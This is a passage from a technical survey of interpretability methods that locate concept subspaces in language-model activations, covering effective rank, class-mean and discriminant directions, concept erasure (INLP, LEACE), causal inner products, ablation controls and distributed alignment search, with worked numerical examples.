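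Forgetting to subtract the mean can also make data look lower-dimensional. Suppose centred data have singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, and leaving the mean in adds a fifth singular value of 20 in a new direction. The data now span five dimensions instead of four, yet the effective rank falls from 3.4 to 2.6 and the participation ratio from 1.8 to 1.1. In Pythia-6.9B, Schulte and Rügamer measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the last-token states of different prompts. If those states have similar lengths, their mean accounts for roughly 80% of their squared length, and one dimension would dominate an uncentred analysis. Nearest-neighbour estimates are unaffected, because shifting all points together doesn't change the distances between them.

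Subtracting the mean does not remove outliers. In many models, the first token of a prompt acquires an enormous activation in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that this alone forces a low entropy. Let M be the squared length of the outlier, R the total squared length of all the other vectors, and α the share of R that lies along the outlier's direction. The variation along that direction is then M + αR, so the largest singular value satisfies

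σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

When M is much larger than R, one direction accounts for nearly all of the total squared length. Take 99 vectors of length 1 and one of length 100, all at right angles to each other. Without the long vector, the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 99. Including it reduces the effective rank to about 20 and the participation ratio to 1.02. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that, in the middle layers of the models it covers, the entropy predicted from the outlier alone almost exactly matches the measured entropy, so the apparent compression of the whole representation there comes mostly from a single token. Wang and colleagues excluded vectors of extreme length, which helps explain why they found the residual stream close to full rank in the same part of the network.

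## How is a subspace found from labelled activations?

Principal components are the directions of greatest variance in a sample, which may have nothing to do with the function under study. When each activation has a label, such as the digit in the prompt or whether a statement is true, we can instead look for directions along which activations with different labels differ. The methods in this section do this without changing the model's computation. They differ mainly in how they handle variation among activations that share a label.

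### Class means

The simplest method averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

If the data come in pairs, such as a statement and its negation, δ is the vector v that minimises the sum of the squared lengths of h₁ − h₀ − v over all pairs. δ gives one direction.

With c classes, PCA on the class means finds the directions along which the averages spread out most. These are the leading eigenvectors of

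B = Σ π_j (μ_j − μ)(μ_j − μ)ᵀ,

where π_j is the share of examples in class j and μ is the overall average. At most c − 1 eigenvalues differ from zero, because the deviations π_j(μ_j − μ) add up to zero and the last one therefore follows from the others. For the ten digits, this method can't return more than nine dimensions, whatever the model does.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a variant for paired data that computes the difference within each pair, subtracts the average difference, and takes the first principal component of what remains. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so labels are needed to determine which end means "correct". Unless one first swaps the order within a random half of the pairs, subtracting the average removes what the differences have in common, and the component captures only how they vary. Without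 the swap, if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, nothing would remain to analyse.

A difference of means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts on average. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed one for each of six concepts, including evaluation and risk. In every model tested, a single principal component accounted for at least 68% of the variation among the six vectors. The paper interprets this component as a shared signal that someone had modified the prompt. But classifiers trained on the same concepts had nearly orthogonal weights, with an average cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B.

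### Discriminants and probes

Suppose the difference of means is (2, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The first coordinate separates the class averages by more, but it is also noisier. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, looks for the direction w that maximises separation relative to noise:

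(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns this ratio into (uᵀΣ^(−1/2)δ)² / ‖u‖², which is largest when u is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)δ. Converting back gives

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

which in the example is (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).

The class averages are 5/√17, or 1.21, standard deviations apart along the difference of means, (2, 1), and 2/√2, or 1.41, standard deviations apart along the discriminant, (0.5, 1). The AUROC is the probability that a random member of class 1 scores higher than a random member of class 0. For normally distributed scores, it equals Φ(s/√2), where s is the separation in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*). This gives 0.80 for the difference of means and 0.84 for the discriminant.

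The discriminant describes how best to tell the two classes apart, so it is better than the difference of means for reading the label, but not for changing it. Adding the difference of means, (2, 1), to every activation in class 0 moves the class average exactly onto that of class 1. Moving the class 0 average along the discriminant direction, (0.5, 1), until its discriminant score matches the class 1 average adds (0.8, 1.6), which is too little in the first coordinate and too much in the second.

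*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two directions are parallel only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, which is always true when the noise is equal in all directions. It also shows that their cosine is at least 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance. In the example, κ is 4 and the cosine is 0.8. In real activations κ can be very large, so this lower bound is weak. Garg and colleagues prove that the vector representing a feature and the probe vector that reads it can be almost orthogonal, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

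A linear probe is a classifier or regression trained on activations. For two classes, the usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of class 1 as 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) and chooses w and b to make the correct labels most probable. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the ideal w is again Σ⁻¹δ. A penalty on the length of w usually keeps the weights small. For a numerical variable, linear regression returns one direction per predicted number.

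| Method | What it optimises | Directions it returns | Most dimensions, c classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | squared error of one shift between two classes | μ₁ − μ₀ | 1 (c = 2) |
| PCA on class means | variance of the class averages | top eigenvectors of B | c − 1 |
| Discriminant analysis | variance between classes relative to variance within them | top solutions of Bw = λΣw | c − 1 |
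| Logistic probe | probability of the correct labels | differences between the classes' weight vectors | c − 1 |

The limit for logistic probes arises because adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to predict whether the model would follow the developer's instructions in the system prompt or a user who asked for the opposite. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the discriminant. The methods found quite different directions. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.02 between the difference of means and the discriminant, 0.07 between the difference of means and the logistic probe, and 0.30 between the discriminant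 and the logistic probe.

### Finding a subspace by removing it

Another way to find the subspace that carries a label is to remove directions from the activations until no linear classifier can predict the label. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to do this. INLP trains a linear classifier, projects the activations onto the orthogonal complement of its weights, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than guessing. The subspace is the span of all the classifiers' weight vectors.

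Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection on GloVe word vectors, labelled by how strongly each word leaned towards "he" or "she". A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of projection. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

The two-dimensional example suggests a different explanation for the number of rounds. The first INLP round would ideally find w = (0.5, 1) and remove it. But δ = (2, 1) is not parallel to w, so the class averages still differ by (1.2, −0.6), and a second classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.70. A second round then removes the remaining direction, which leaves nothing of the plane. Removing δ instead would have made the averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that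 a single projection along the difference of means protected gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining structure of the word vectors less.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why this works by proving that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average activation. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which shows that a linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by its class average. If the class averages are equal, this replacement makes the predictor's output constant, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

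Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, projects out the directions that correlate with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. For two classes, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · [wᵀ(h − μ) / wᵀδ], with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

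LEACE therefore measures the label with the discriminant and subtracts along the difference of means. In the example, an activation at (3, 0) relative to the overall average has a discriminant score of 1.5, and wᵀδ is 2, so LEACE subtracts 1.5/2 = 0.75 times (2, 1) and leaves (1.5, −0.75). An orthogonal projection would subtract 1.2 times (2, 1). If the classes are the same size, the mean squared change is 3.75 for LEACE and 4.65 for the orthogonal projection. The two methods are the same when the activations have equal variance in every direction. *MidSteer* (2026) works out this special case.

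LEACE again removes at most c − 1 dimensions for c categories. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from a layer of BERT, an older language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information linearly readable. The extra deletions can mislead researchers about which layer matters most. Erasure with INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, but erasure with LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11.

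Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B, which raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting a random subspace of the same dimension left the loss at 0.69, so the damage depends on which directions are removed. A similar eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, so anyone using it would have greatly overestimated how much part of speech matters.

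The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If class 0 is always 0 and class 1 is equally likely to be −1 or 1, both classes average zero, but the absolute value reveals the class. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP. The later layers of a transformer are also non-linear, so they may still be able to use a concept that LEACE has erased. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear classifier without destroying other information is intractable in general.

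The guarantee is limited even for linear scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking when the class averages are equal. Suppose class 1 always scores 0, while class 0 scores 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced sample correctly. A logistic probe would miss this difference between the classes because its best weight is zero. Information can also remain within subgroups. If the gender difference among nurses is the opposite of that among surgeons, the overall averages may match even though gender is readable within each profession.

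### Angles depend on the inner product

Every symmetric, positive definite matrix M defines an inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv. With M = I, the vectors (2, 1) and (−2, 1) form an angle of about 127 degrees. They are orthogonal with M = diag(1/4, 1), which amounts to dividing the first coordinate by its standard deviation in the earlier example. Yao and colleagues point out that any claim about cosines requires an inner product, although a difference of means can be computed without one.

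Two probes with a low cosine may therefore still behave alike. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) have a cosine of 0.20, but if the second coordinate hardly varies in the data, they make almost identical predictions. Replacing M by the covariance of the activations fixes this, since the resulting cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used this covariance-weighted cosine to compare a probe trained on one kind of true and false statements with a probe trained on another. It explained 98% of the variance in how well the first probe worked on the second kind, whereas the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Ying and colleagues extended the result to other models and topics, where the weighted cosine always explained at least 93% and the ordinary one as little as 6%. When the reference directions were differences of means, the weighted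 cosine's figure fell to 79%.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product suits the model's unembedding vectors. The probability of a token y is proportional to exp(λ·γ_y), where λ is the final activation and γ_y is the token's unembedding vector. Replacing every γ_y by Aγ_y and λ by A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every probability unchanged, so the training objective does not determine an inner product.

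Park and colleagues choose a causal inner product, which makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. English–French and male–female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English–French and English–Russian are not.

To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, measurements of separable concepts are uncorrelated. This narrows the choice but leaves d free numbers in a d-dimensional space. The simplest setting of those numbers gives

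M = Cov(γ)⁻¹,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening, which rescales the unembedding vectors to have equal variance in every direction. If γ_W is the average difference between the unembedding vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen", it serves as a probe on λ, and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W is the vector to add to λ to change the concept.

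In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the 27 concepts tested were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. Most of the exceptions made sense, such as those among related verb forms. Adding the male–female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word without changing the preference between "king" and "King". The shift towards "queen" is partly built into the method. Because M is positive definite, adding the vector must raise the female word's score relative to the male word's in any pair whose difference is parallel to γ_W. The experiments used only the model's last activation, so they do not show which inner product is appropriate in the middle layers.

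Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, and found orthogonality where their theory predicted it for hierarchies such as animals and mammals. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening produces this result almost regardless of the concepts. It reports similar orthogonality, with the same code, for joy and sadness, which ought to be opposites, for categories filled with random objects, and for untrained unembedding matrices. Whitening can make all token vectors exactly orthogonal only if a model has no more tokens than dimensions, but even with more tokens, two random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.02.

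I find this objection persuasive as far as near-zero values are concerned.

Non-zero inner products are more informative than those near zero, since chance does not readily explain why verb forms or language pairs group together. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats non-zero causal inner products between language concepts as signs of a remaining association.

Other evidence on whitening is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) obtained meaningful features from a whitened unembedding matrix but not from the original one, so whitening helps that training method. However, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product.

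In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argued that no single flat geometry is enough. They measure the distance between two activations by how much the predicted probabilities differ. To steer with a probe β, they add it to the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current token probabilities, instead of adding it to λ. For a small change, this amounts to adding a multiple of Cov_λ(γ)⁻¹β to λ. The formula resembles the one in the original proposal, but the covariance now weights each token by its predicted probability, so it changes with the context.

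### Choosing the rank and checking the result

The limit of c − 1 is the largest number of dimensions a method can return, which may differ from the number needed to predict the labels. One way to choose the rank k is to fit the directions on training data, keep the first k, and measure how well they predict the label on held-out data. A reasonable choice is the smallest k that matches a probe on the full activation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) applies this test for k = 1, comparing a difference of means with a logistic probe on all 1,024 dimensions. If both predict equally well, one direction is enough to separate those two classes in that dataset. If k is chosen using the held-out results, the final accuracy should be measured on a third set of examples.

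Held-out data are essential because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, even a random one. In discriminant analysis, the estimated Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With somewhat more examples, the inverse exists but magnifies errors in the directions of least variance. Replacing Σ with Σ + εI, where ε > 0, makes the matrix invertible and limits this magnification. As ε grows, the discriminant approaches the direction of the difference of means.

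Shuffling the labels shows what a method finds by chance. Class averages computed from shuffled labels still differ and usually span all c − 1 dimensions, so only eigenvalues clearly larger than the shuffled ones are worth interpreting. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes fell to about 50% accuracy with shuffled labels, but a classifier given only the type of instruction, the prompt style and which instruction came from the system reached 80%. The discriminant's 97% is well above that baseline, but the 81% for the difference of means is barely above it.

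A direction can classify held-out examples accurately even if another sample would give a very different direction. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1 within each class, the true class averages are 5 units apart, and there are 50 examples per class. The error in the estimated difference δ then has a squared length of about 4,096 × 2/50 = 164, compared with 25 for the true difference. Directions estimated from two independent samples have a cosine similarity of about 0.13, yet each classifies new examples with about 82% accuracy. With 5,000 examples per class, the cosine similarity rises to 0.94.

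*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a sentiment direction changes with the examples used to estimate it. The study split pairs of pleased and annoyed messages into two halves with no shared topics, estimated a direction from each half, and computed the cosine between the two directions. Across four models, the cosine at the last token ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English and from 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. In the model with the lowest cosine, a probe still classified Yoruba sentiment with 62.5% accuracy. Differences of means were more stable than the weights of logistic probes in all 23 comparisons. For two subspaces of dimension k, the corresponding measure is the trace of P₁P₂ divided by k, where P₁ and P₂ are the orthogonal projections onto the subspaces. It is 1 for identical subspaces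 and about k/d for random ones, where d is the dimension of the activation space.

A stable direction can still represent the wrong variable. In one Yoruba test, the most stable sentiment direction at any layer had a split-half agreement of 0.94, but it also had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction that separated long sentences from short ones.

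## Does finding information in a subspace show that the model uses it?

Even when a direction tracks the intended variable, the model may not use it to produce its output. Untrained networks already preserve much readable information about their inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy from a BERT model with random weights. In a trained network, a variable can also be readable as a by-product of something else. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that the nesting depth of brackets is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read depth from any layer that counts both kinds.

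*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the SAE features that matter most to a truth probe with those that matter most to the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features that ranked highly for both changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%.

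### Necessity and sufficiency

A necessity test removes the part of the activation inside the subspace and checks whether the model can still do the task. A sufficiency test keeps only that part. With μ for the average activation, the model continues from

h_without = h − P(h − μ) in the first test, and

h_only = μ + P(h − μ) in the second.

Many studies use zero instead of μ. Another kind of sufficiency test inserts Ph from one run into another, as in an interchange intervention. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) notes that the complement of a candidate set of attention heads is hard to define. A subspace, however, has an exact orthogonal complement once we choose an inner product.

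A subspace can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a layer stores the same yes-or-no variable in two coordinates, each 0 or 1, and that removing a coordinate means setting it to 0. If the later layers answer "yes" when either coordinate is 1, each coordinate is sufficient and neither is necessary. If they answer "yes" only when both are 1, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the first case overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks, which lets several incompatible explanations pass the same causal test.

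A sufficiency test can also succeed trivially, because any subspace of a layer will appear sufficient if deleting the whole layer barely changes the output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies both tests to small groups of neurons and guards against this problem by also checking that the layers themselves are necessary.

### Copies and counterweights

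Jiang gives a simple example of a failed necessity test. Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. Whether the model's accuracy falls depends on which copy the later layers read, but the intervention hasn't removed y in either case.

Removing a single probe direction could also mislead in networks that Jiang trained to track, for example, whether a string of bits had contained an odd number of ones so far. It reduced accuracy on this parity task by at most 4.9%, which alone would suggest that the networks hardly needed the information along that direction. Jiang then used INLP, which removes one probe direction after another. In a transformer with 128-dimensional activations, removing an average of 96 directions eliminated 95% of the accuracy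 above chance, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension caused a loss of 0.1%. However, one network of a different type still solved the task after 23 removals, when new probes performed at chance.

Copies can also exist in other components. Earlier work on GPT-2 small identified eight "backup" attention heads that take over when three primary heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that these backups rank near the bottom of all heads when one removes a single head at a time, but near the top once the primary heads are gone.

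Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of the compensating parts oppose the signal all along, so they need not switch on after the damage. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the correct answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4. Deleting the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 6. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the neurons that carry a true-or-false verdict in four language models. The contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed in proportion to that strength, and 52 of the 68 opposed the signal.

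The choice of outcome measure can also hide an effect. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, removed fifteen SAE features that respond to particular names in GPT-2 small, and the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts. Removing such a feature lowered the score gap between the right and wrong names by 0.7, but the gap averaged 3.7, so the answer rarely changed. A large effect, in turn, doesn't show that a subspace contains every direction involved in a behavior. For example, researchers first tied chat models' refusal of requests to one direction and later to several.

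### States the model never normally produces

Setting part of an activation to zero may distort the activation as well as remove information from it. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to 4 removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 also removes the distinction, but puts the neuron far below its value for false statements. On the scale Ahmad and colleagues use, 1 is the neuron's normal value for the statement's own class and −1 is its value for the opposite class, so an activation of 0 is at −4 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. The later layers therefore receive an exaggerated signal of falsehood for every statement.

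Interchange interventions use values from real inputs, but may combine them into an activation that real inputs don't produce. If activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured such departures for three common methods, including SAE reconstruction. A departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary inputs, because the output may then change as predicted for the wrong reason.

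### Matched controls

Removing enough of an activation will damage performance on almost any task, so every removal needs a control, most commonly the removal of a random subspace of equal rank. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used INLP to remove grammatical-dependency labels from BERT, which took 779 projections. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 9%, but 779 random projections reduced it to 5%, so the drop doesn't show whether BERT uses those labels. A removal based on class means needed 41 projections and reduced accuracy to 79%, while 41 random projections left it at 94%.

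Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the correct labels back to the edited activations. Accuracy recovered to 97% after the mean-based removal and to 87% after INLP, which had evidently deleted other useful information.

Two subspaces of the same dimension can contain very different shares of an activation's squared length. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains k/d of it on average, or 0.8% for 32 out of 4,096 dimensions. The first 32 principal components usually contain far more. A comparable control subspace therefore has the same average ‖Ph‖², where P projects the activation h onto the subspace, as well as the same dimension.

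In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of matching. They looked for directions along which activations vary in each of several tasks while the model generates its answer. On seven sets of questions, removing 48 such dimensions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, while matched random removals changed it by 0.3.

Shao and colleagues also tested the complementary subspace. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, removing the shared subspace changed 449 answers. Restoring the missing component at a single generation step corrected 86% of them, and patching a random subspace corrected 5%. Changes confined to the complement corrected none. (Restoring the component at every step corrected all 449, but that simply undoes the removal.)

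Restoring a component taken from a different question worked about as well as restoring the original, so the restored part need not contain anything about the current question. Some of the damage may come from losing a constant, because the removal deletes the average activation in the subspace along with the variation.

The final control is to test the model on an unrelated task. If removing a "digit subspace" also ruins answers about geography, the subspace is not specific to digits. The subspace in *DecodeShare* would fail this test, since removing it lowered accuracy on six of the seven question sets, but it was not meant to be specific to one task.

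### A readable subspace that a bracket model does not need

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, and each closing bracket had to match the most recent one still open. Depth is the number of brackets still open, so in the string ([{}]) the depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The distance between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the tree formed by the nesting. The models chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2% of the time when its partner was ten or more positions back.

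The distance probe is a linear map that makes distances between projected activations match distances in the tree. In the model with 64-dimensional activations, Sharma and colleagues removed between 2 and 64 dimensions aligned with this probe, and compared the result with removing random subspaces of equal rank. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each removal.

| Dimensions removed | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
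|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |
| 64 | 93.1 | 95.9 |

At 64 dimensions, both removals delete the entire activation, so the last row is not a real comparison. At 16 and 32 dimensions, the effect of removing the distance subspace varied by about 45 points around its mean. The result is clear only at low rank, where removing the distance subspace had much less effect than removing a random one. Removing the depth direction had no effect in four models trained on harder versions of the task.

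Attention mattered far more. The head in the second layer puts about 98% of its attention weight on the matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection in the harder versions, accuracy fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

The models may still use distance or depth. The distance probe was poor, with a correlation of 0.35 and a larger squared error than a constant guess. Depth was easier to read, but Jiang's argument applies to it, because other copies may remain after one direction is removed. The accuracy measure also tests only the type of closing bracket, which does not depend on how many brackets are open. In a transformer trained to output the depth itself, Jiang found that removing 32 directions eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, while removing random directions eliminated 4%.

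The probe's location also matters. The probe reads the final layer's output, after attention has found the matching bracket, so a variable that guided the attention may no longer be needed there. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that such a variable guides attention. Removing eight probe-aligned dimensions from the second layer's queries and keys reduced the attention weight on the matching bracket by 0.78, but they report no random control for that test.

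The same research group did find that removing a hierarchy subspace hurts performance in larger models. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for depth and distance while models found paths through small trees, and then repeated the experiment on school mathematics problems. In a 14-billion-parameter chat model, removing the distance subspace lowered the mathematics score by 33.8 points, while removing a random subspace of equal rank lowered it by 6.2. But they had restricted their probes to the first ten principal components, which contain about 90% of the variance in most layers, so the random subspace must have removed much less of the activation. On the tree task, removing the first six principal components did about as much damage as removing the six-dimensional hierarchy subspace, so the damage may not have come from losing the hierarchy.

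### Testing the steps of an arithmetic formula

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, avoided choosing a subspace by replacing everything that one position sends to another. They trained three ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D, counting from zero on the right, is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.9 and the answer is 15. The models answered 99.83% of test questions correctly, on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

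The formula suggests that a model might first compute B^D and then the quotient. Linear probes at the position of D, which comes last in the prompt, recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, while a regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50. These results seemed to confirm the two steps, but the probes also did well on untrained networks with the same architecture, in some cases nearly as well as on the trained ones.

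To test what the output positions read from the position of D, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values there with those from another prompt, the donor. If these vectors carried the quotient, a donor with a different N should change the answer. With N = 100, for example, the quotient is 6.25, so the answer should change from 15 to 6. The models kept their original answer every time the donor differed only in N or only in B. When it differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases.

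The output positions therefore use this route to get information about which digit is requested, even though the quotient is readable at the route's source. This happens in the early layers, since blocking the route in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%.

In a further search, Darade and Thorat kept only about 20% of the candidate attention connections and preserved 93.4% accuracy. In this reduced network, N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes. The study did not analyze the computation within the output positions, so the models may still compute a quotient there.

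### Language subspaces

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier proposal that weakening language-specific directions in the middle layers helps a model reason in many languages. It separates three questions: how much of the difference between languages a subspace captures, whether the language can still be identified from the activations after the subspace is removed, and whether editing the subspace improves answers.

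They fitted the subspaces on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. They recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first method finds up to ten main directions along which the average activations for the eleven languages differ. The second, DiffPCA, takes each activation, subtracts the average over all translations of the same problem, scales the differences to equal length and applies PCA.

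A subspace captures the share ‖Uᵀv‖²/‖v‖² of v, the difference between the activations for two translations of one problem. Punglia and colleagues fitted the subspaces on half of the MATH problems and measured capture on the other half. In the middle layers where capture was lowest, ten dimensions captured 42% to 61% of the difference, depending on the model and method. On MGSM, a separate set of 250 school problems with professional translations, subspaces fitted on all of MATH captured 24% to 46%. In two of the four models, ordinary PCA, which used no language labels, captured more on MGSM than the subspaces built from language averages. The subspaces therefore overlap with the directions in which activations vary most overall.

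Removing a ten-dimensional subspace computed from each language's average activations did not erase information about the language. In three models, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original activations fell from 100% to between 24% and 36%. But new classifiers trained on the edited activations identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, in all four models and with every subspace tested.

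The test of generated answers used a gentler edit and was run only on Qwen2.5-7B. In its standard form, the edit shrinks the language component by 30% in the middle layers and enlarges it by 30% in the last layers. Because this rescaling can be reversed, it does not test whether the component is necessary. Without the edit, the model solved 62.8% of the MGSM problems and almost always answered in the language of the question. With the most accurate of 37 variants of the edit, it solved 65.8%, but only 80.6% of its answers were in the right language. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

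Editing a single dimension raised that combined score to 64.2%, although Punglia and colleagues selected this variant on the same problems they used to evaluate it. In another test, they left the activations unedited and replaced the prompt's worked examples and answer cue with Chinese versions. On the nine languages other than English and Chinese, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. Switching to a language in which the model does better can therefore raise accuracy as much as editing a language subspace does, so a gain from such an edit is weak evidence that language-specific directions interfere with reasoning.

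## How can a subspace be learned by intervening, and whose effect does it measure?

With the methods described so far, a researcher first chooses a subspace from labels or variance and then tests it with an intervention. The intervention can also do the choosing. Rearranging the earlier formula for an interchange intervention, with h_b and h_s for the base and source activations, gives

h_new = h_b + UUᵀ(h_s − h_b),

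where the columns of U again span the subspace. If we know what the model should output after the swap, we can adjust U by gradient descent until the model outputs it. The result is a subspace that changes the output as intended. Whether the model itself uses that subspace in the same way is a separate question, and researchers disagree about how to answer it.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from a causal model, a small program that the researcher proposes as an account of how the network solves a task.

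Their first example is a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 for false and 1 for true, and its activation is

h = x₁(0.94, 0.34) + x₂(−0.34, 0.94).

The network outputs "true" if the two entries of h add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed causal model has one variable for each input and outputs "true" if both variables are true. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first variable from the source should change the output from "false" to "true".

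To test whether the first coordinate of h contains the first variable, we can replace its value in the base activation, (−0.34, 0.94), with its value in the source activation, (0.60, 1.28). This gives (0.60, 0.94), whose coordinates sum to only 1.54, and the answer stays false. Swapping the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes true. The network represents the first variable along a direction that combines both coordinates, so neither coordinate alone contains it.

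DAS finds such directions in five steps:

1. Choose a variable in the causal model, a place in the network and a number of dimensions k.
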